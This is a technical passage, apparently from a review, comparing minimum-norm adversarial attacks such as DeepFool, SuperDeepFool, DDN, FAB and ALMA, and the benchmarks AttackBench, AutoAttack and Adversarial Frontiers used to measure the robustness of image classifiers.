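| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 (78°) | 0.80 (37°) |

DeepFool does well on LeNet, a small network like those in the original experiments. On the two larger networks, its perturbations are closer to parallel to the boundary than perpendicular to it.

If the boundary were flat, the cosine would also equal the ratio of the shortest possible length to the length found. For the parabola, the cosine at the boundary is 0.971, and 0.971 × 0.457 is 0.444, close to the true 0.442. For WRN-28-10, the same calculation would make DeepFool's perturbations almost five times the shortest possible length. This estimate is rough because the boundary is curved and the table uses the gradient at $x_0 + r$, which lies past the boundary. In a separate test on ResNet-18, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first moved each image back to the boundary with a line search, but the cosines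 still did not cluster around 1.

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are better aligned than DeepFool's, but their cosines of 0.72 and 0.80 are still well below 1, so they also fail the test of optimality.

### The extra projection

Each DeepFool step is the shortest one from the current image. SuperDeepFool adds a step that measures from the original image again. Let $\tilde x$ be the image at which DeepFool stopped, and let $w$ be the gradient there of the new label's score minus the old label's score. The new step is

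$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde x - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

This formula treats the boundary as a hyperplane through $\tilde x$, perpendicular to $w$, and finds the point on it closest to $x_0$. The new perturbation is parallel to $w$. It is never longer than the old one, because its length is the old length times the cosine of the angle between the old perturbation and $w$.

The multiclass algorithm runs as follows:

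1. Record the original label $c$ and set $x = x_0$.
2. While $x$ has label $c$, carry out lines 3 to 5.
3. Run DeepFool from $x$ until the label changes. Call the result $\tilde x$.
4. Compute $w$, the gradient of the score gap between the new label and $c$, at $\tilde x$.
5. Replace $x$ with the projected point given by the formula above.
6. Return $x - x_0$.

If the projection moves the image back into its old class, the loop runs DeepFool again from there; otherwise it ends. The projected point may still lie past the boundary, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues add a line search at the end.

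In the parabola example, DeepFool stops at (0.875, 0.375), where the gradient is (1.75, 1). The projection changes the perturbation from (0.375, 0.375) to about (0.444, 0.254), with length 0.512. The label is still the new one, so the loop ends after one round. The line search then shortens the perturbation to (0.384, 0.219). Its length of 0.4418 matches the true distance to four decimal places, whereas the line search without the projection gave 0.457.

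The algorithm belongs to a family that alternates $m$ DeepFool steps with $n$ projections. The version above continues the DeepFool steps until the label changes and then projects once. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave the best results of the versions tested:

| Version | Median L2 size | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 step, 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 step, 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
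| 3 steps, 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| Steps until the label changes, 1 projection | 0.10 | 32 |

Three projections in a row did worse than one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections undo the DeepFool steps' progress toward the boundary, since every projection shortens the perturbation.

SuperDeepFool can also stop at a boundary point that isn't the closest one. For the same parabola, the gradient at the image (0, 0) is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight up to (0, 1), exactly on the boundary. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Its length is 1, but the boundary points (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5) are only 0.866 from the image. A perturbation can therefore meet both necessary conditions for a minimum without being the smallest.

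### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a separate result for each of the two operations. The first concerns DeepFool steps on a two-class classifier $F$. It assumes that the gradient of $F$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, that a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original image contains a boundary point, and that the gradient has length at least $\zeta$ everywhere in the ball. If

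$$\varepsilon < \left(\frac{\zeta}{\beta}\right)^2$$

then, according to the proposition, the steps converge to a point on the boundary.

The square in this condition is a mistake. The ratio $\zeta/\beta$ is a distance in the same units as the pixels, so its square can't be compared with the distance $\varepsilon$. With the square, whether the theorem covers a given network depends on how the pixels are scaled. For example, if $\zeta/\beta$ is 0.5 for pixels between 0 and 1, the printed condition requires a radius below 0.25. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, $\zeta/\beta$ becomes 127.5 and its square is about 16,256, so the limit becomes almost 64 on the original scale.

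The proof in the appendix supports a simpler condition. Let $s_n$ be the length of step $n$. Each step makes the linear approximation zero, so the remaining gap comes only from curvature and is at most $\beta s_n^2/2$. To find the length of the next step, DeepFool divides this gap by the length of the gradient, which is at least $\zeta$:

$$s_{n+1} \le \frac{\beta}{2\zeta}\, s_n^2$$

The steps therefore shrink whenever $s_n$ is below $2\zeta/\beta$. Two points in the ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $\varepsilon < \zeta/\beta$ is enough as long as every step stays inside the ball. The assumptions don't ensure this, because if the slope gets steeper on the way to the boundary, even the first step can overshoot and leave the ball.

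The square came from the proof in the first version of the paper, *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), where one symbol stands for both the steepest possible slope of $F$ and the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. If $M$ stands for the slope and $\beta$ for the rate, the same argument gives $\varepsilon < \zeta^2/(M\beta)$, which has the right units. Both versions end the proof with another condition, $\beta\varepsilon/\zeta^2 < 1$, which doesn't follow from the one in the proposition.

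Even with the right radius, the result, like Polyak and Tremba's, guarantees that the steps reach the boundary, but not necessarily at the nearest point. It also excludes networks with kinks in their response, because no finite $\beta$ exists for them.

The second proposition concerns repeated projections. Each projection multiplies the length of the perturbation by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. If that angle doesn't approach zero, the length falls by at least some fixed proportion again and again, so the perturbation shrinks to nothing and the image returns to where it started. The proposition doesn't guarantee that the image ends up on the boundary, since a perturbation can line up with the gradient deep inside the old class.

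SuperDeepFool alternates the two operations. Neither proposition covers the combination, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for the complete algorithm.

### How much smaller the perturbations are

The evidence for SuperDeepFool is therefore mainly experimental. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbations. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last row is for an MNIST network that other researchers trained to resist attacks.

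| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Ratio | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 14 and 25 |
| ViT-B-16 (CIFAR-10) | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 19 and 32 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 23 and 37 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ImageNet) | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 34 and 49 |
| Robust network (MNIST) | 5.31 | 1.37 | 3.9 | 43 and 52 |

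SuperDeepFool's figures are upper bounds too, so DeepFool's true errors may be larger than these ratios. But on WRN-28-10, five slower attacks found medians between 0.10 and 0.13, which makes it less likely that 0.09 is far above the true median. DeepFool also failed to change the label of some images, including 6.6% of those for the robust MNIST network, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on every image for all five networks.

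A line search alone fixes only part of the problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added one to both attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks, three of them adversarially trained. It shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%, but they remained between 9% and 78% longer than SuperDeepFool's. The largest difference was on the ordinary network, a WRN-28-10, where the line search reduced DeepFool's figure from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool reached 0.09. In the parabola example, overshoot was the main error. On this network, direction was. (The paper gives 0.19 for DeepFool here and 0.26 in its main comparison, without explaining the difference.)

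DeepFool can distort comparisons between networks because the factor by which it overestimates distances varies from one network to another. The two ImageNet networks have the same architecture, but only one was adversarially trained. Measured by DeepFool, adversarial training raised the median distance from 0.31 to 1.36, a 4.4-fold gain. Measured by SuperDeepFool, it raised the distance from 0.09 to 0.80, a gain of about 9-fold (between 8.4 and 9.5, allowing for rounding). DeepFool understated the gain by about half because its overestimation factor was about twice as large on the undefended network.

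The bias can also go the other way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median perturbation rose from 0.40 without max-pooling to 0.90 with it, which would make max-pooling look like a powerful defense. SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21.

DeepFool even ranked two of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the wrong order by robustness. It found perturbations of size 1.73 for the first and 1.36 for the second, and a line search did not change the order. SuperDeepFool found smaller perturbations, 0.91 and 1.04, and four other attacks also ranked the second network as more robust.

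### Provable limits on the error

All these comparisons set one attack against another. A proof could say how far an attack's answer is from the true minimum, and Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained such a result for a simpler search than DeepFool. They compute the gradient once, at the original image, and follow that direction in a straight line until it meets the boundary. In the two-class case, let $t$ be the distance traveled and $d$ the true minimum. For images close enough to the boundary,

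$$d \le t \le \rho\, d$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between $\sqrt 2$ and 2. The left-hand inequality holds for any successful attack. The right-hand one is the valuable part because it turns an attack into a guarantee: no perturbation shorter than $t/\rho$ can change the label. With $\rho = 1.461$, for example, a measured distance of 0.30 would mean that the true minimum is at least 0.205.

Near the boundary, the proof requires the gradient at the image to point in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the closest boundary point, and the boundary to be flat enough to fit between two nearby parallel hyperplanes. The closer the gradient is to the right direction, the more the boundary can bend before the straight line misses it, and a flatter boundary allows a larger error in direction. Brau and colleagues find that $\rho \approx 1.461$ balances the two requirements best. The guarantee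 then holds for images whose distance from the boundary is less than about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length divided by the fastest rate of change of the gradient. This is the same kind of ratio as $\zeta/\beta$ in the convergence condition for DeepFool. For an affine classifier the gradient never changes, so the guarantee holds at any distance.

For a deep network, nobody knows this ratio. Brau and colleagues instead estimated the permitted distance from sample images and found it to be small. On their CIFAR-10 network it was 0.13, while the average image was about 0.49 from the boundary. They ran four standard attacks with budgets of $t/\rho$. On two of the four datasets, no attack succeeded on any image within the estimated distance. On each of the other two, an attack succeeded on one image, which the guarantee should have ruled out. These two successes don't contradict the theorem,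 because it requires a true bound and Brau and colleagues had only an estimate from samples.

Their experiments also provide a separate check on DeepFool. For reference distances, they used a slow penalty search of up to 10,000 optimization steps for each penalty weight, adjusting the weight 12 times. The average distances were:

| Network | DeepFool | Straight line | Reference | DeepFool's excess |
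|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.71 | 1.65 | 1.33 | 29% |
| LeNet (Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 32% |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 47% |
| MicronNet (German traffic signs) | 3.14 | 3.67 | 2.62 | 20% |

DeepFool did better than the straight-line search on three of the four networks, although only the straight-line search has an error bound. The straight-line search was accurate, however, for images very close to the boundary.

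The excesses of 20% to 47% are much smaller than the roughly threefold errors in the SuperDeepFool experiments. Brau and colleagues used smaller networks and reported means instead of medians, and their reference search may have missed shorter perturbations. It isn't clear how much each of these contributes to the gap.

### Exact distances

For a small network, a solver can in principle compute the true minimum. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a part of the input space where the network is affine, and finding the nearest boundary point within that part is a standard optimization problem. A network with only 50 units, however, has up to $2^{50}$ patterns, about a quadrillion. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but Croce and Hein (2020) note in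 *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that exact methods, even when available, do not scale to large networks.

A compromise is to accept a small, known error. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) replaces the continuous range of images with a finite grid. If the grid is fine enough relative to how fast the scores can change, the smallest successful perturbation on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most half the grid spacing, measured in the chosen norm. With a spacing of 0.02 and a grid minimum of 0.50, the true minimum would lie between 0.49 and 0.50. But if each pixel of an MNIST digit could take only three values, the grid would contain $3^{784}$ images, a 375-digit number and far too many for any program to check one by one.

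For networks the size of ResNet-50, the best estimate of DeepFool's error therefore still comes from stronger attacks, which give only a lower bound on that error.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Mikołajczyk and colleagues tried to improve DeepFool by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one, and an adjustment based on Adam, an optimizer often used to train networks. They also rescaled the steps and added a final search that repeatedly halves a correction to the last step. They tested these changes on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, using small subsets of ImageNet.

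The final search reduced perturbation size most consistently. On ResNet-50 with 64 × 64-pixel images, it lowered the median relative perturbation size from 3.63 to 2.27 millionths but increased the running time from 129 to 339 milliseconds per image. With larger images, the median fell by only 6%. Dividing each step by 1.3 also made the perturbations smaller, with little extra computation on the smaller images. Momentum and the Adam-based adjustment reduced the number of steps but usually produced larger perturbations. With the Adam-based adjustment, the average number of steps on the smaller images fell from 1.87 to 1.35, but the average perturbation became almost five times larger.

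These results agree with the finding that DeepFool overshoots, but they are weak evidence for a better attack. Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared their variants only with the original DeepFool, not with SuperDeepFool, and didn't test any adversarially trained network, so it isn't clear whether the variants correct the error of direction. The sizes are also puzzling, because the original DeepFool experiments found average relative perturbations of about 2 to 3 thousandths on ImageNet networks, hundreds of times larger than the ResNet-50 figures here. Mikołajczyk and colleagues do not explain the gap. Saving the image in an ordinary format with 256 brightness levels would also erase perturbations of a few millionths.

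Other recent variants adapt DeepFool to data from cars. Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attack detectors that raise an alarm when a reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. They subtract the threshold from the error to get a function that is zero at the boundary, then apply the usual step. After each step, they adjust the result so that it remains a valid message and changes only packets the attacker injected. They warn that this may hinder convergence, and try several overshoot factors to compensate. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) speeds up the search by adding the accumulated perturbation at every round, instead of only the newest step. It limits the gradient's entries and scales the steps down to keep the changes from growing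 too large. These modifications may help an attacker evade a detector, but they abandon the shortest-step rule, so the length of the resulting perturbation is a poor measure of the distance to the boundary.

Researchers still use the original algorithm to measure robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) applies it to classifiers with several kinds of defense, including adversarial training, and presents the distances as "worst-case robustness". *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) is more careful and treats the distances from its attack, FGSM, as upper bounds. The difference between an upper bound and the true smallest distance matters most when comparing defenses, because DeepFool's error depends on how a network was trained.

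## Which attacks measure robustness best today?

The best measurements today come from attack ensembles, in which evaluators run several attacks on the same model and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Evaluators combine attacks because no single one finds the smallest perturbation for every image on every network. Newer attacks usually find smaller perturbations than DeepFool, though most need many times more computation.

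Every minimum-norm attack has to change the label and keep the perturbation small. The attacks differ mainly in how they balance these two aims.

### Penalties and multipliers

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combines both aims in one formula. In the version given by *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, the attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimizes

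$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x')\Big)$$

with all pixels between 0 and 1. The second term is the margin loss. It measures how far the target class $t$ trails its strongest rival, and it is zero once $t$ takes the lead. The older L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the new label.

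The toy classifier $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$ shows why the margin loss helps. At the white image, A leads B by 5 points, and the lead shrinks by 5 for each unit of distance toward the boundary. After a distance $s$, the formula gives $s^2 + c(5 - 5s)$ up to the boundary at $s = 1$, and just $s^2$ beyond it. The minimum is at $s = 0.5$ when $c = 0.2$, which leaves the label unchanged, and exactly at the boundary for any $c$ of 0.4 or more. Cross-entropy would keep falling as confidence in B grew past the boundary, so a large $c$ would produce an unnecessarily long perturbation.

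Deep networks are less orderly, and the attack has to run a full optimization for each of several values of $c$, which makes it very slow.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced ALMA, which adjusts the weight during a single run. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the image keeps its old label and falls after the image crosses the boundary. In the toy example it would settle at 0.4. Standard augmented Lagrangian methods solve a complete optimization problem between adjustments, so they are too slow to compete with other attacks. ALMA updates the perturbation and the multiplier together and smooths the multiplier with a moving average. It also works with measures of size other than norms, such as CIEDE2000, a formula for color differences.

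### Attacks with a moving radius

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes repeated gradient steps, shrinking the perturbation to fit the budget whenever it grows too large. Several minimum-norm attacks work the same way but change the budget as they run.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of these, DDN. It uses the gradient only to choose the direction in which the perturbation moves. A separate rule sets the perturbation's length, or radius, which shrinks after each success and grows after each failure. If the boundary is 0.6 away in the direction of the search, the radius starts at 1.0, and each change is 10%, the radius falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. The attack fails at 0.59, so the radius rises to 0.65. DDN needed as few as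 100 iterations to match the best L2 attacks of its time.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, which extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Mura and colleagues describe FMN as alternating between adjusting the radius and moving the perturbation toward a wrong label within that radius.

APGD-min is a newer attack of this kind, which Scionis and colleagues built from APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. It records the shortest successful perturbation so far, shrinks the radius toward that length after a success, and expands the radius after a failure. These changes get smaller over the run. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and restarts from the best adversarial example it has found.

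### Attacks that linearize the boundary

FAB, the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, is the most similar to DeepFool of these methods. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary near the current image with a hyperplane and projects onto it. But FAB projects both the current image and the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. After finding an adversarial example, it also moves the image part of the way back toward the original.

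On the parabola from the SuperDeepFool example, projecting the original image gives a smaller perturbation than projecting the current one. Starting from (0.5, 0), DeepFool stopped at (0.875, 0.375), 0.530 away, although the nearest boundary point was 0.442 away. Moving 10% of the way back gives (0.8375, 0.3375), which is still in the new class. Linearizing there and projecting the current image onto the resulting hyperplane gives a perturbation of length 0.458, while projecting the original image onto the same hyperplane gives 0.443, almost the true minimum.

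FMN and APGD-min use linearization only to choose a radius. Both can estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing a gap or loss by the dual norm of its gradient, a ratio like DeepFool's. APGD-min does this for its first radius, and FMN does it until it first finds an adversarial example. The Carlini-Wagner attack, DDN and ALMA follow gradients but don't calculate where a linearized boundary would be.

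### Sizes and costs

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks, except the more recent APGD-min, with DeepFool and SuperDeepFool. Each entry gives the median L2 size, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Attack | Robust network (MNIST) | WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
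| DeepFool | 5.31 (43) | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | – (90,000) | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 1.46 (1,000) | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 1.34 (1,000) | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 3.34 (10,000) | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 1.26 (1,000) | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 1.37 (52) | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

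SuperDeepFool, which adds a projection from the original image to DeepFool's steps, found the shortest perturbations on three of the four networks and needed far fewer gradient computations than the other newer attacks. On the MNIST network, ALMA's perturbations were 8% shorter than SuperDeepFool's but took 19 times as many gradient computations. ALMA also had the lower median perturbation size on a CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN's adversarial examples, 0.71 against 0.73, although SuperDeepFool had the lower mean.

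On the MNIST network, several attacks failed to change the label of some images. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images and FMN on 89%. Results also depended heavily on the number of iterations. With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, ALMA's median perturbation quadrupled and FMN's success rate fell to 68%. DeepFool and SuperDeepFool don't need a preset number of iterations because they stop when the label changes.

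In a small test of L-infinity versions of the attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation sizes were 0.019 for SuperDeepFool, 0.024 for FMN, 0.025 for FAB and 0.031 for DeepFool. The order was the same on a second network.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced SuperDeepFool, and such comparisons tend to favor the new attack. Cinà and colleagues found that papers regularly report that a new attack beats its predecessors while using different models, code and computing budgets. They built AttackBench to test attacks under the same conditions.

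### Scoring attacks against the best known result

AttackBench gives each attack at most 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. It records the smallest successful perturbation found, even if the attack itself would have returned a later, larger one. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. To include fixed-budget attacks, they ran each one up to ten times, doubling or halving the perturbation budget until they had bracketed the smallest one that worked, then narrowing the range.

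Nobody knows the true minimum distances for these networks, so the benchmark uses the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Here is how that works for two attacks, P and Q, on five correctly classified images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Attack Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Best | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

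The distances in the bottom row give the best known robustness curve, which reaches zero at $\varepsilon_0 = 1.5$. The benchmark scores an attack by the area $A$ under its own curve, measured up to $\varepsilon_0$:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unperturbed images, which is 100% in the example. The area is then the average distance, with distances above 1.5 counted as 1.5. It is 0.86 for P, 0.80 for Q and 0.72 for the best curve, so P scores (1.5 − 0.86)/(1.5 − 0.72), or 82%, and Q scores 90%. An attack whose perturbations were all twice as long as the best ones would score 54%.

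On the CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD tied for the highest average score under L2, at 92.9%. DeepFool was among the worst attacks, and its Foolbox implementation scored 40.6%. The scores for individual networks explain much of this difference. The table uses the Foolbox versions of DeepFool and DDN, and the FAB and ALMA versions from AdvLib, another open-source library.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DDN | FAB | ALMA |
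|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Certified defense | 57.6% | 88.7% | 86.1% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27.1% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 62.5% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 0.9% | 83.2% | 1.2% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% |

DeepFool trailed on every network, but its worst result was on the one with obfuscated gradients, where FAB also failed. Without that network, DeepFool's average would be about 50%. ALMA scored highest of the four attacks on two networks but did poorly on two others, so its average understates how useful it can be.

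Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalize or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the length of the step. Many also reduce the step size during the run, while DeepFool does neither.

The benchmark also showed large differences between implementations of the same attack. On the undefended network, Foolbox's FMN scored 66% under L2, while the original code scored 98%. For DeepFool, Foolbox scored 67% and ART, a third library, scored 48%. APGD under L1 fell from 91% with the original code to about 26% in ART, because ART repeated the attack from five starting points and used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore urges practitioners to check an implementation before using it to judge a model.

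AttackBench ranked DDN first under L2 on ImageNet too, but it did not test SuperDeepFool. In the earlier comparison on ImageNet, DDN's median perturbation was almost twice SuperDeepFool's. SuperDeepFool's advantage has yet to be tested under AttackBench's conditions.

### AutoAttack

Most evaluations of defenses use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that measures robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, also uses it. AutoAttack consists of APGD with cross-entropy, a targeted version of APGD with a loss based on logit differences, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right. Evaluating a fragile network therefore takes little compute, while a robust one can take thousands of queries per image.

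Minimum-norm attacks can speed up this ensemble. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced its slowest component, the targeted APGD attack, with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the new ensemble used 23% to 65% fewer gradient computations. It was at least as strong on five of them, where robust accuracy was unchanged or fell by up to 4.2 percentage points. On the sixth, robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher, so the new ensemble missed some errors that the original found. Running SuperDeepFool before the full original sequence avoids that risk and still made the evaluation up to twice as fast.

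### Choosing an ensemble for a given number of queries

Scionis and colleagues published *Adversarial Frontiers* in July 2026 as an alternative to AutoAttack. They object that AutoAttack tests only one perturbation budget, doesn't show how close it comes to the best known attack, and doesn't let evaluators choose how much computation to use. Their ensembles combine minimum-norm attacks and produce a whole robustness curve with a preset number of queries.

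The pool contains seven attacks: DDN, FMN, ALMA, APGD-min, σ-zero (for L0), and the primal-dual methods PDGD and PDPGD, which update the perturbation and a constraint weight together. It doesn't include DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, FAB or Carlini-Wagner.

Many of the attacks come in several variants. Some start from random perturbations, and others aim at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, though any wrong label counts as a success. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and Scionis and colleagues recorded the shortest distance every 10 queries. Their "attack frontier" is the shortest distance the full pool finds for each image when every run has its maximum length. They score ensembles against this frontier with AttackBench's optimality index.

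Running the full pool on every new model would be expensive, so a greedy algorithm selects a cheaper ensemble:

1. Start with no queries assigned to any run.
2. Consider every permitted way to raise one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. For each option, divide the gain in average optimality by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio.
5. Repeat until the total budget is full or no change helps.

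If one change would add 6 percentage points for 200 queries and another would add 10 points for 500, the algorithm makes the first change because it gains more per query. It may miss the best ensemble, since it never takes queries away from a run. But extending the budget only adds to the existing runs, so an evaluator can start with the 4,000-query ensemble and later continue to 8,000 or 12,000.

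Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The algorithm chose its ensembles using 17 of the models, and the other 13, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, were held out for testing. Average optimality on the held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the first 17, so the ensembles also worked well on models that weren't used to choose them.

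Under L2, the ensemble's 12,000 queries were split into 6,100 for PDGD, 3,000 for ALMA and 2,900 for APGD-min. DDN received none, despite its top rank in AttackBench. An ensemble benefits from attacks that succeed where the others fail, so an erratic attack like ALMA can add more than a strong one that succeeds on the same inputs as the rest.

The comparison with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models came out as follows:

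| Number of models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality, 4,000 queries | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Optimality, 12,000 queries | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy at the standard budget, 12,000 queries | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest under L2. At the standard perturbation budget, robust accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack. For one ImageNet model, it was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack had failed to find existing adversarial examples for almost 5% of the images.

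AutoAttack still did better at the standard L-infinity budget, finding a lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13 models, including all five ImageNet models. The differences were small, averaging 0.2 points (two images out of 1,000) and never exceeding 0.9. AutoAttack uses all its queries on that one budget, while the ensembles spread theirs over the whole curve. Most of the models had also received adversarial training under L-infinity, the setting in which researchers have tuned attacks most thoroughly.

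AutoAttack's optimality scores are approximate because it doesn't return a minimum distance. Scionis and colleagues instead ran it at up to ten budgets per model and joined the resulting points with straight lines. This makes very small differences in optimality hard to interpret, including AutoAttack's leads of less than 0.2 percentage points on the three L-infinity models where it scored higher at 12,000 queries.

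The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all miss the same short perturbation, an ensemble can score close to 100% and still overestimate the distance.

### Why rankings change with perturbation size

Ranking models at one budget compares them at only one point on their robustness curves, and the curves can cross. Suppose five test images all lie 0.6 from model A's decision boundary, while two of them lie 0.3 from model B's and the other three lie 1.2 from it. At a budget of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 60%. At a budget of 1.0, A drops to zero and B stays at 60%.

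Scionis and colleagues found a similar crossing between two CIFAR-10 models under L2. At the standard budget of 0.5, the model trained only against L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for the model trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. At larger budgets, the second model had the higher robust accuracy.

When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by five or more places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some movement is inevitable, because a ranking at a very small budget mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at a very large budget nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero. But if two models swap places near the standard budget, an evaluator could choose a different defense.

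To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each model's curve with that of a hypothetical best defense, whose distance for each image is the longest that any tested model achieved. The two models whose curves crossed scored almost the same, with 60.4% for the one trained against three norms and 59.5% for the other. But averaging over the whole curve can hide a weakness at small perturbations, which may matter most in practice.

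The choice of norm changed rankings even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity came 16th of 20 under L2. A model trained against L1 attacks ranked first under L1 and 16th under L-infinity.

Two perturbations of the same size in the same norm can also look very different. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far L1 attacks could change any single pixel value. With limits of 32/255 or less, the attacks spread the change over more pixels. They kept a median of 97% of their success on standard models, while the largest change to any pixel value typically fell by 80%.

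Comparing whole curves can also save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new model early, because further queries can only lower its curve. This rejection could be wrong, since the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it enough to change the order.

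### How masked gradients inflate distances

Any attack that relies on gradients can give badly wrong results when a defense distorts them. DeepFool is especially vulnerable because it divides the score gap by the length of the gradient. If the gap is 0.5 and the gradient has length 0.1, DeepFool takes a step of length 5. If the scores jump and the label changes only 0.1 from the image, that step is 50 times too long, because the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect the jump.

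The network with obfuscated gradients in AttackBench behaves much like this. Its defense keeps only the strongest responses in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch units on or off and make the class scores jump. Foolbox's DeepFool changed the label of every image, but its perturbations were so large that its optimality was only 0.9%. AdvLib's APGD reached an optimality of 96% on the same network.

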